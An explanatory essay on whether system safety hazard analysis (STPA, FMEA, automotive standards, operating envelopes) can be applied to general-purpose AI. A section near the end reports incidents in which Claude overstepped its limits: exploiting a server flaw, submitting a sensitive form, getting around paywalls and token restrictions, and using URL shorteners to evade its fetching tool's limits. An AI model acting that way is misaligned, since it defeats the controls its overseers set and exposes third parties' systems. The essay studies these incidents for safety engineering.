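# System safety engineers on whether hazard analysis transfers to general-purpose AI

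## What is hazard analysis, and how does STPA carry it out?

Hazard analysis is the work of finding out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds it. It is part of system safety, the engineering discipline that identifies, eliminates and controls hazards across a whole system, including the people and organisations in it. Engineers developed the methods of hazard analysis on missiles, aircraft and nuclear plants. Some now ask whether they work on general-purpose AI, meaning an AI model or product that people can use for many tasks its developer has not listed in advance.

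Much of that discussion concerns one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it. She wrote *Safeware* (1995) and then *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), her main account of the theory behind STPA. Leveson and Thomas wrote the working manual, the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

### Losses, hazards and the system boundary

Leveson and Thomas begin with losses, which are any outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, an injury, a leak of private information or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions in the environment are at their worst.

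The two definitions differ because engineers control only part of what determines whether anyone gets hurt. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the number of deaths depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's designers can prevent the release but cannot change the wind, so the release is the hazard and the wind lies outside the system boundary, the line around the parts that the analysts can design or control.

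This definition is stricter than the everyday use of "hazard". "Aircraft in flight" could end in a death, but nobody wants to prevent it, so it is not a hazard. "Brake failure" is not one either, because it describes a component's failure, which is a possible cause of a hazard. The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. An analyst who wrote down "brake failure" would look for reasons why brakes break, and could easily overlook the case where the brakes work but never receive a command.

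By the same logic, a program cannot be a hazard on its own. Surfing Complexity's *Thoughts on STAMP* (2020), an engineer's blog post, relays Leveson's remark at a workshop that software is a list of instructions, which cannot hurt anyone but can cause something else to do so. Roel Dobbe, who applies Leveson's theory to AI, later makes a similar point about AI models.

### Safety and reliability

Leveson's central complaint about her own field is that it has mostly tried to make systems safe by making their parts reliable. A reliable part does what its specification requires for as long as it should, but a system is safe only if it produces no losses.

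Her standard counterexample is the Mars Polar Lander. The software had to cut the descent engines as soon as sensors in the spacecraft's legs detected touchdown. Unfolding the legs also produced false touchdown signals. Engineers expected this noise, but nobody had put it in the software's requirements. The software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface in response to the false signals, even though the sensors behaved as expected and the software met its requirements.

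Leveson and Thomas also describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Again no part was broken, but when the cars went onto a ferry, its movement disabled them, and the whole ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived.

A system can also be unreliable but safe. If a train can't leave the platform because a door sensor has broken, the service is unreliable, but the passengers are safe.

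### STAMP and the process model

Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events in which one failure causes the next. Leveson replaced this model with one called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which losses result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. Component failure is one of several ways control can fail.

In STPA, control is a loop in which a controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback about it, and keeps it within a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. The controller may be a program, a pilot or a manager. These loops form a hierarchy. For example, air traffic control directs the flight crew, and the crew directs the aircraft's automation. Leveson and Thomas also count regulation, insurance and company culture as forms of control. They let the analyst decide how far up the hierarchy an analysis should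 go.

Every controller has a process model, which is its representation of the thing it controls. In a person this is a mental model, and in software it is usually a set of stored variables. The controller uses this model to choose its commands, so a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command when the model is wrong.

In *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson explains two runway accidents this way. Both aircraft had software that, while the plane was in the air, blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after touchdown. In Warsaw, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and hydroplaned. The software's feedback indicated that the plane was still flying, so it blocked the reversers despite the pilots' command, and the plane ran off the end of the runway.

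In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down so softly in a crosswind that the switches on its landing gear did not register the weight. The software again blocked the reversers, but this time the pilots were also mistaken. They believed the reversers were deploying as usual, so they increased engine power to stop faster, and the plane accelerated into a highway embankment. Retraining the crew or replacing a switch would have addressed at most half of the problem.

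### The four steps on a train door

STPA turns this theory into a procedure. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) demonstrates it on an automatic train door.

The first step is to name the losses and hazards. The losses are injuries from falling out of the train, being hit by a closing door, or being stuck inside during an emergency. Thomas derives three hazards from these losses: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or passengers or staff cannot get out in an emergency.

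Step two is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each process and what feedback comes back. Here a door controller sends open and close commands to the doors. The hazards determine what its process model must contain. One hazard involves a person in the doorway, so the controller needs a value for whether the doorway is clear. Likewise, it needs values for whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. Each value needs feedback to keep it current, so if the diagram has no arrow supplying one of them, the analyst has already found a design flaw.

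In step three, the analyst looks for situations in which each command would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways, and the table gives examples of each from Thomas's analysis.

| How the command is unsafe | Open the doors | Close the doors |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No command during an emergency evacuation | No command before the train moves off |
| Given when it should not be | Train is moving, or not at a platform | Person in the doorway |
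| Mistimed | Too late after an emergency begins | Before passengers have finished boarding |
| Stopped too soon | Doors only partly open in an emergency stop | Doors not completely shut |

A missing "open" command at an ordinary stop is not in the table because, although it annoys passengers, it leads to none of the three hazards. An operator who regards delay as a loss has to add delay to the list in step one.

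Whether a command is unsafe depends on the situation, and Thomas includes the situation in the formal definition of an unsafe control action. The definition has four parts (*S*, *T*, *CA*, *C*): the controller, whether it gives or withholds the command, the command, and the context. (Car engineers have a related idea in the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which an automated system should work.) If a context consists of four facts, each true or false, there are 16 possible contexts for each command. A computer can list them all, and the engineers then strike out the harmless ones.

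The formal version also exposes contradictions. Let *P* be the contexts in which giving a command causes a hazard, and *N* those in which withholding it does. A safe controller must withhold the command everywhere in *P* and give it everywhere in *N*, so no safe rule exists if *P* and *N* overlap. A fire on a moving train looks like such an overlap for the "open" command, because people may fall out if the doors open and burn if they stay shut. No door controller can resolve this conflict, so Thomas suggests changing the train to let passengers escape into the next carriage. The analysis is much easier because a door's hazards involve so few facts about the world.

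Step four is to find the scenarios that would cause each unsafe control action. Suppose the controller closes the doors on someone. It may have done so because its process model held the value "doorway clear". That value could be wrong because a sensor failed, the signal arrived late or corrupted, or the designers never included a sensor. The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but the doors do not carry it out.

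STPA produces a set of written requirements. The first kind inverts the unsafe control action, as in *the door controller must not give the close command while a person is in the doorway.* Engineers then use the scenarios to write more specific requirements. They might add that the controller must treat the doorway as occupied whenever the sensor's signal is missing or out of date. If an interlock keeps the train from starting with its doors open, that rule would strand the train at the platform each time a sensor broke, which is the trade of reliability for safety described earlier.

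### FMEA, and why software does not wear out

The usual point of comparison is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, or FMEA, which reliability engineers first set out as a procedure for weapons systems in 1949. It works from the bottom up. The team lists the components, then the ways each can fail, then the effects of each failure. In the common scored version, the team rates every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiplies:

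risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice in time. Suppose a doorway sensor that sticks at "clear" scores 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 4 for detection. Multiplying these gives 108, out of a possible 1,000. If a warning chime that stops sounding scores 3, 6 and 6, its product is also 108, although only the sensor failure is likely to leave someone badly hurt. The product helps a team decide what to look at first, but it doesn't measure risk.

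Thomas's more basic objection is that every row of the worksheet begins with a failure, and only one at a time. If the train stops short of the platform and the doors open because nobody wrote a requirement about platforms, no component has failed, so the worksheet has no row for the accident. The analysis would have missed the Polar Lander accident in the same way. The team also spends effort on failures that could never hurt anyone.

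Software makes this worse. When a valve corrodes and sticks, engineers call it a random failure, and they can estimate its rate by counting how often valves of that type stick. Software does exactly what its instructions specify, so when it behaves dangerously, the fault was there from the start, in the code or, more often according to Thomas, in the requirements. Engineers call this systematic failure. Adding a second valve protects against a random fault in the first, but running a second copy of a program doesn't protect against a systematic one, because both copies contain the same mistake.

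In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus, a technical writer at Google, describes how the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself on its first launch after one piece of software passed a number to another that could not handle it. The receiving code had worked on Ariane 4.

Thomas concludes that a probability of software error is close to meaningless, because engineers either know of an error and should fix it, or do not know of it. That seems too strong. A fault stays the same but the inputs vary, so engineers can measure how often a program goes wrong under a given pattern of use. That rate holds only while the pattern of use stays the same.

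### The evidence for STPA

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, often involving software or accidents in which nothing failed. Some comparisons used systems that had already had an accident, and the organisers didn't tell the analysts about it. In some of these, only the STPA team found the cause. In *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering*, Leveson says that there have been hundreds of evaluations, some of them controlled studies, and that all of them favour STPA. She adds that where cost was measured, STPA cost a small fraction as much as the other methods.

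Both authors have built their careers on the method, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops for the details. The method never did worse in hundreds of reported comparisons, but people may have chosen to report only the favorable ones. The comparisons also usually count the scenarios or design flaws an analysis finds, rather than the accidents it prevents. The blind comparisons are better evidence because the right answer existed before the analysis began.

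The method also depends on the person using it. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but no such proof covers the list of losses or the diagram, and a controller missing from the diagram will be missing from every later step. Step four was loose enough that Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, proposed a more structured version, partly to make the results depend less on the analyst. STPA is a worst-case method and does not give probabilities, so a team choosing between two hazards can rank them by the losses they lead to but not by how likely they are.

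Google runs STPA on its own software services, which tests the method outside aviation and heavy industry. The loss there is usually an outage or a privacy breach. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) summarises a pilot that Falzone and Thomas described in 2021. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is a large benefit for so little labour, but it was judged in hindsight, and Mylius mentions no second team that tried another method on the same service.

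In *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, Falzone and Sloss (2024) describe such a defect in a program that trims the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could object, but it notified no one. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. The program had worked as designed, but its process model was wrong, and the system had been in a hazardous state for weeks. Falzone and Sloss report that later analyses each took some engineer-weeks and together uncovered hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage. This is the company's own account, and it has no comparison group.

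Holthaus reports that engineers found it hard to choose the right level of abstraction for a control structure, and that a two-day workshop was too short to teach it. They still needed an expert to guide them afterwards. Google then expanded the training to a three-day workshop on all four steps. About half of those who registered for the first one attended, and most attendees never tried STPA on their own systems.

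## Why does Dobbe argue that a general-purpose model cannot be called safe on its own?

Leveson holds that software cannot hurt anyone by itself. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes the same point about AI models and draws stronger conclusions from it. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. Her book came out in 2012, long before anyone sold a general-purpose model, so the conclusions about AI are Dobbe's.

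| Leveson's lesson | What Dobbe applies it to |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | Software that predicts crime |
| A chain of events is too simple a description of an accident | A fatal Tesla crash in 2016, with Autopilot on |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Fraud detection in the Netherlands |
| Operators' errors come from the environment they work in | An Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
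| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | Large language models |
| Systems drift towards higher risk, and predictably so | Audits, accident investigations and incident reporting |
| Blame gets in the way of safety | Boeing's 737 MAX |

Several of these lessons concern companies more than software. After the Uber crash, US investigators named the test driver's conduct as the probable cause, but they also faulted the company's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. The lessons about reliability and about software matter most for general-purpose AI.

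### Hazards belong to systems

Suppose a police force buys software that predicts crime. Its developers can test the model for bias and adjust it until its outputs meet some measure of fairness. But if officers already patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily, they will keep making more arrests there. Those arrests become training data for the next version of the model, which then predicts more crime in the same places. An analyst who draws the system boundary around the model will miss this feedback loop because it includes police patrols and arrests.

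Dobbe would therefore extend the system's boundary to include the source of the data and the officers' use of the predictions. Dobbe also wants the analysis to cover institutions such as regulators, because designers cannot control everything that leads to harm and other people have to take responsibility for the rest.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows the harm a narrow view can cause. Authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many ran up large debts and had to sell their homes or cars, and some cases ended in divorce or suicide. In 2020 the country's data protection authority concluded that officials had used a risk classification system. According to Dobbe, algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income.

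Dobbe argues that the Dutch system lacked a process model. A controller needs one, along with a way to act on the process, feedback about its state, and goals that include the safety constraints. The system could act, since it informed decisions about families. But it relied on illegitimate inputs, had no representation of what a false accusation does to a household, and had no constraint that ruled out such an accusation. Dobbe thinks that designers who had modelled the effects on families' finances and health would have seen the hazard and provided a proper route of appeal.

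That judgement is made in hindsight, but it is plausible. The system had one job and a known group of people subject to it, so someone could have listed what might go wrong for them. It is much less clear what the process model of a general-purpose model should represent when one customer uses it to rank benefit claims and another to write marketing emails.

### The curse of flexibility

A bridge designer is limited by the strength of steel. Software has no such physical limit, only the limit of how much complexity people can understand. Developers therefore keep adding functions, and when something goes wrong, they often add another layer of code instead of rethinking the design. Leveson calls this the curse of flexibility. She wrote in 2012 that nearly all serious accidents involving software in the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, not coding errors. She added that the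 most serious problems arise when no one clearly understands what the program should do or what it must never do.

Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case. Nobody can tell what a large model will do by examining its internals. Companies also build their products on models that other companies trained, which separates the software's developers from the people who know the hospital or benefits office where it will run. Leveson's remarks about requirements describe conventional software. Dobbe extends them to language models, calling these models "unsafe by design".

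Dobbe warns at the end of the 2022 chapter that it would be naive to expect system safety strategies to apply straightforwardly to AI, because its flexibility makes it hard to write down a process model or a control structure. The strategies may be most useful for helping people decide whether AI is a good idea for a given job. Dobbe adds that whoever draws up process models and control structures exercises power over the people in them, and wants those at risk to have a say.

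### The case against "safe general-purpose AI"

In January 2025, 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. About a week later, Dobbe (2025) replied in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. The report defines the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as a user interface or content filters. Dobbe objects that this definition of a system leaves out users, and therefore also leaves out remedies such as training requirements, working procedures and bans.

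The main argument goes like this:

1. Safety is a property of a whole system in use, including its people and surroundings.
2. Engineers derive the safety requirements for each part, such as an AI model, from the hazards of that system.
3. A developer releases a general-purpose model without knowing which systems it will become part of.
4. The developer therefore has no system hazards from which to derive requirements, and no basis for calling the model safe.

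Dobbe argues that developers can measure only reliability on the model alone, for instance how consistently it avoids a certain kind of output. As an example of reliability without safety, Dobbe cites face recognition, which has become more accurate and can therefore help a government that wants to persecute a minority do so more effectively. AI weather forecasts in aviation are sometimes wrong but can still be used safely, because crews receive live measurements and have trained for sudden changes in the weather. A wrong forecast therefore usually leads to financial losses rather than deaths.

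### What follows from the argument

If Dobbe's argument works, nobody can call a model either safe or unsafe without specifying a context. A steel bolt is also made before anyone knows what it will hold together, and that doesn't make it dangerous. Dobbe nevertheless answers "in some ways, yes" to the question of whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, arguing that generality pushes them into more complex domains with their own hazards. That may be true, but it is a separate claim about complexity and needs its own evidence.

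Dobbe argues that calling a model safe is an incomplete claim, because it doesn't specify the system the model is part of. One can complete the claim by naming a system, or by claiming that the model is safe in every realistic system. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a claim of the second kind when it discusses safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to the report, a developer might argue that an AI system cannot cause unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting.

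The claim is easy to defend for some models. A program that sorts photographs of cats won't help anyone make a nerve agent, wherever they install it. Nobody could defend the claim for a capable general-purpose model across all losses, since someone will always find a harmful use, as with face recognition. But it might still hold for one particular loss, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and Dobbe's argument doesn't rule that out.

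Dobbe also suggests that in many safety-critical settings it may be more logical to avoid general-purpose AI and use simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse. This is sensible where a simple model works about as well. But the weather example shows that people can use a fallible component safely if the rest of the system catches its mistakes, and the Dutch benefits system did enormous damage even though it had only one purpose. The choice depends on how well the surrounding system can catch each model's errors, which an analyst has to work out case by case.

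Dobbe also criticises the belief that bigger models are better. Those remarks date from early 2025, but the argument doesn't depend on them, because a far more capable model would still reach the market without a system around it. Dobbe is a little harsh in saying that the *International AI Safety Report* is stuck in technical terms. The report recommends several independent layers of defence, including controls outside the model, and Dobbe acknowledges that it mentions system safety, though not in its executive summary.

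### The York engineers' alternative

Three safety engineers at the University of York share Dobbe's starting point but want to keep the work on models. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "downstream" for the traditional analysis of a product in its setting, and "upstream" for the tests that AI developers run on a model's general capabilities. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it must limit the force it uses when it touches frail residents. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near.

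They also know from experience how hard it is to analyse a component without knowing the system it will be part of. One of them advised on an electric motor for cars. A manufacturer might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels. Analysing every possible arrangement was harder than analysing an actual design, and a motor has far fewer uses than a language model.

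Even so, McDermid and colleagues at York think upstream results can help the downstream analyst. Developers already know some of the general ways models go wrong, which the York engineers call "deviation classes". One is distributional shift, where a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. An analyst working on a self-driving car would turn this into specific questions. If the model was trained on French roads, for example, the analyst would ask whether German signs differ in ways that matter, such as being a different size, which would change how far away the car can detect them.

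This resembles HAZOP, an older hazard analysis method from the process industries, in which a team goes through a design with prompts such as "omission" or "too much". The results would go into a safety case for the application, with the evidence about the general-purpose model in a separate module. The engineers describe the deviation classes as speculative and call for research on them.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, shows why the translation is necessary. According to McDermid and colleagues, it includes objectives such as benefiting humanity and rules such as protecting people's privacy. An STPA requirement is much narrower, such as not closing a train door on someone in the doorway.

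The York engineers are as reluctant as Dobbe to judge a model by its test scores. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. When the York engineers wrote, jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, succeeded in tens of percent of tests. They say that whether this rate is acceptable depends on the use, even though it looks hopeless beside that target. They also doubt that anyone can make a strong case that a model is incapable of harm without understanding its internals, which weakens the claim about every realistic setting.

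In a companion paper, *AI Guardrails*, they and Kester Clegg adapt layers of protection to general-purpose AI, so that a harmful output has to get past several controls. Developers now routinely use several layers of controls. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a common stack that includes input checks, output monitoring and continuous red teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its flaws. The evidence that these layers work is mostly empirical, and they rarely come with guarantees.

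How much the layers help depends on whether they miss the same outputs. Suppose three filters each miss one harmful output in ten. If their misses are independent, only one in a thousand gets through. But suppose all three use the same underlying model, and it cannot recognise a type of harm that makes up one in fifty harmful outputs. Then at least one in fifty gets through, and adding more filters that use that model won't help. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure. McDermid and colleagues raise this problem as an objection to using one AI system to assure the safety of another, since two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar weaknesses.

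McDermid and colleagues' proposal joins upstream and downstream work when a company adapts a general-purpose model to one purpose, such as planning ships' voyages. The proposal is least complete, and Dobbe's argument is strongest, when people use the model directly for whatever they like, because there is no single application to analyse. They suggest that national AI regulators should concentrate on those uses, but a regulator would also struggle to list the hazards.

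### Who acts on the results

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, mostly agree with Dobbe. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of a model's performance.) They treat benchmark scores for bias, safety or alignment as properties of a component, necessary for responsible design but not enough to establish safety. They also raise the issue of power, since a test does little good if a company's leaders can release the product whatever the result.

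Their example of a wasted warning is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a stress test that showed a rise in interest rates would endanger the bank's bonds, and responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed. The test had already shown the danger, so improving it would not have prevented the collapse.

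Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running, as a partial answer. Its engineers persuade management to agree in advance on how much downtime is tolerable. Once a service exceeds that amount, they can delay new features without arguing the point again. Executives can usually override the rule, but they face some consequences for doing so.

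Kroll and colleagues take this as evidence that AI is less exceptional than many people think. Dobbe's caution about flexibility suggests otherwise, and Dobbe seems right here. An online service has a short list of losses, such as downtime and lost data, so managers can set a threshold for each. But nobody has a complete list of the losses a general-purpose model could cause.

### Claude on real websites

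In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form that it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

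Dobbe and the York engineers wrote before these incidents, so applying their arguments here is an interpretation. The remedy fits Dobbe's view well, because the hazard lay in the combination of model, tools and network, and Anthropic removed it by changing the network. Without an internet connection, Claude cannot submit a form on a real website, whatever its tendencies. Anthropic had also added a similar control after earlier incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes it as a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

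But the token, the fee and the limits on the fetching tool were also constraints outside the model, and Claude worked around them. Unlike a train door, a model may find a way around a constraint, so an engineer can't tell whether the constraint will hold without knowing something about the model. This supports the York engineers, because downstream analysts could use that knowledge for every product that gives the model similar tools.

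A system safety engineer might suspect that Claude had a faulty process model and mistook a real site for part of a simulation. Anthropic tested that explanation on a different, more serious set of incidents, in which it had given its models cyberattack exercises. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. Better feedback would not have been enough in that case. Anthropic adds that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack. This is the kind of claim about context that Dobbe asks for.

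Cutting off the internet is also an option only when the work doesn't require it. A company whose product must browse the web needs another constraint, and its engineers will design a better one if they know that Claude has used URL shorteners to get around a limit.

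## What do car safety standards ask for that a general-purpose model lacks?

According to Dobbe, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot derive safety requirements for it, because nobody has specified the system it will be part of. Car engineers have such a specification, and most of their later work depends on it. They work to four main standards.

| Standard | Current edition | What it covers |
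|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Harm from malfunctioning electronics |
| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | Harm from a function that falls short without any fault |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First, 2024 | AI in road vehicles |

ISO 26262 is under revision. A draft of one part of the next edition went to ballot on 14 October 2026, according to ISO's catalogue entry for *Road vehicles* (2026). UL's blog post *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) gives 2027 as the earliest release date and lists AI among the topics.

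### What the standards cover

An analysis under ISO 26262 begins with an "item", the system or function being analysed. The US road safety agency NHTSA published a worked example for automated lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. The item includes the control module, the sensors that detect the lane, the connections between them, and the driver. The analysts assumed that the brakes and steering worked properly. They found five hazards, such as the car leaving its lane or a muddled handover between the system and the driver. They rated each hazard in 48 driving situations, defined by the car's speed, the type of road, whether the driver is manoeuvring, and whether pedestrians are present.

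ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. If a car's camera works but the software fails to recognise a faded lane marking, ISO 21448 applies. Most language model errors would also fall under ISO 21448, because no component has malfunctioned when, for example, a chatbot invents a court ruling.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for a particular application in a specified environment, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert who worked with Underwriters Laboratories to develop the first edition, said this approach gives developers flexibility while the technology changes quickly. They can choose their own arguments and evidence, but they still have to state what the vehicle is for and where it will drive. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach of the two older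 ISO standards to AI components, but it too is limited to road vehicles.

An automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which its driving automation system is "specifically designed to function", including weather, geography, time of day, and features of the road or traffic. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) quote this definition from ISO 34501 in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*. The term comes from driving automation, not from ISO 26262. They also write an ODD as computer code, specifying Sweden, traffic on the right, lanes 2.8 metres wide and clear lane markings, so that a program can check whether a test scenario lies inside it.

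Aviation and rail have since taken up the idea. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, recommends ODDs for every use of AI. Its example, however, is a model with a single job, finding defects in photographs of welds.

### How a rating depends on the use

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S1 to S3, where S3 means people may well die. Exposure runs from E1 to E4 and measures how much of its operating time a car spends in the situation. Controllability runs from C1 to C3, where C3 means the people involved can hardly prevent the harm. An event rated zero on any scale is taken out of the process. Otherwise, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A, the least demanding, to D.

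Engineers look up the level in a table, but adding the three class numbers gives the same result. A sum of 7 means level A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

In one of NHTSA's examples, a car travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway drifts off the road while the driver isn't paying attention and hits a solid obstacle. The analysts rated severity S3 and controllability C3. They rated exposure E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in this situation. The table shows what happens if only the exposure changes.

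| Exposure | Severity + exposure + controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|
| E1, very low | 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 | A |
| E2, low | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | B |
| E3, medium | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | C |
| E4, high | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

The crash is equally deadly in every row, but the level determines how carefully the company must work. According to *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide by the software vendor Jama Software, engineers may write requirements in ordinary language at level A, while level D has the strictest rules on hardware failures and reviewers' independence.

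ISO 26262 doesn't apply to chatbots, but its method for rating hazards can illustrate the problem with a general-purpose model. Suppose a model states a drug dose ten times too high, which could kill someone (S3, the standard's highest severity class).

- In a hospital tool that staff use for prescriptions all day, exposure is E4. If a pharmacist checks every dose, controllability is C1, and the level is B.
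- In an app that advises patients at home, exposure is also E4, but nobody checks the dose. Controllability is C3 and the level is D.
- In a tool for writing adverts, someone may ask about a dose once in a long while. Exposure is E1, controllability is C3 and the level is A.

The model and the mistake are the same in all three cases, so the model's developer has no single exposure value to enter. Usage logs are of limited help. If 2% of all conversations concern drug doses, they might make up 2% of every product's conversations, or one product in fifty might handle nothing else.

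If the developer of a general-purpose model assumed the worst case, almost every serious hazard would be rated D, the highest level, and the rating would no longer help anyone decide what to work on first. Car engineers already give each hazard the highest level it reaches in any situation. NHTSA's analysts also chose C3, the worst rating for controllability, for cars without a steering wheel because the standard gave no clear guidance.

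ISO 26262 also has a procedure for parts that a supplier develops before anyone knows which car they will go in, such as the electric motor that the York engineers described. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how the part will be used, and the carmaker checks them against the actual vehicle. An AI developer could do the same for a few common uses, but the analysis would not cover other uses.

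### Khlaaf's operating envelope

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a March 2023 report for the security company Trail of Bits, safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that AI needs something like an ODD. The report reached a preprint server only in June 2026. The models it discusses, such as GPT-3 and Bard, are long out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on how capable they were.

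Khlaaf argues that evaluating the risk of general models is "intractable" without a defined operating envelope, because they have too many applications and therefore too many risks. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle for every domain. Khlaaf therefore considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a model for all conceivable tasks, and recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, because the same hazard may have different sources and consequences in different uses.

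Khlaaf also distinguishes safety from alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. In engineering terms, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what the system should do. For example, a self-driving car should move into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Setting that limit requires knowing that the system drives a car.

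Khlaaf proposes defining the envelope with an ODD that has five categories. The table applies them to one of the report's examples, a program that classifies skin lesions. Its training data under-represent some groups, so it may miss cancers on non-white skin.

| Category | What it covers | Skin cancer example |
|---|---|---|
| Application or domain | The field of use | Human health |
| Users or agents | People who use, build or are subject to the system | End user |
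| Vector | The part or interface through which the hazard arises | Training data |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability or religion | Race |
| Assets | Things of value to the organisation, such as money or equipment | Data |

Assessors go through the categories and ask what hazards arise when categories interact. Khlaaf lists 17 sample domains and 19 sample protected characteristics, which already make 323 pairs. Choosing one domain reduces that to 19 pairs, which is a practical reason to assess one use at a time.

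The categories are better for thinking of hazards than for marking a boundary. An engineer can measure whether a lane is 2.8 metres wide, but "human health" has no measurable boundary, and a conversation about cooking can turn into one about diabetes. The report also gives only three example hazards and no complete assessment, so it doesn't show how well the categories work in practice.

Khlaaf acknowledges that defining the use doesn't solve everything. Safety engineers normally set a tolerable level of risk for each hazardous event and then design protection to meet it. Khlaaf thinks they cannot do this properly for machine learning, because its failures are novel and unpredictable, and nobody can quantify them as engineers do for control systems.

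The other limit is that many of the methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as comprehensive testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), don't carry over to machine learning. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so checking the design reveals little about the model's behaviour.

### Open roads and open tasks

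Roads are open-ended too. One example in the scope of UL 4600, which GlobalSpec reproduces, is a fire with a crowd in the street, hoses across the road and injured people calling for driverless taxis. But if a vehicle cannot handle such an environment, its safety case must expressly exclude it.

An operational design domain (ODD) doesn't make roads predictable, but even at the scene of a fire, the vehicle has one task, the main losses are known, and it can usually stop. With a general-purpose assistant, the user chooses the task, so the possible losses can change from one message to the next. Refusing is the closest thing to stopping, but it can do harm if someone needs urgent medical advice.

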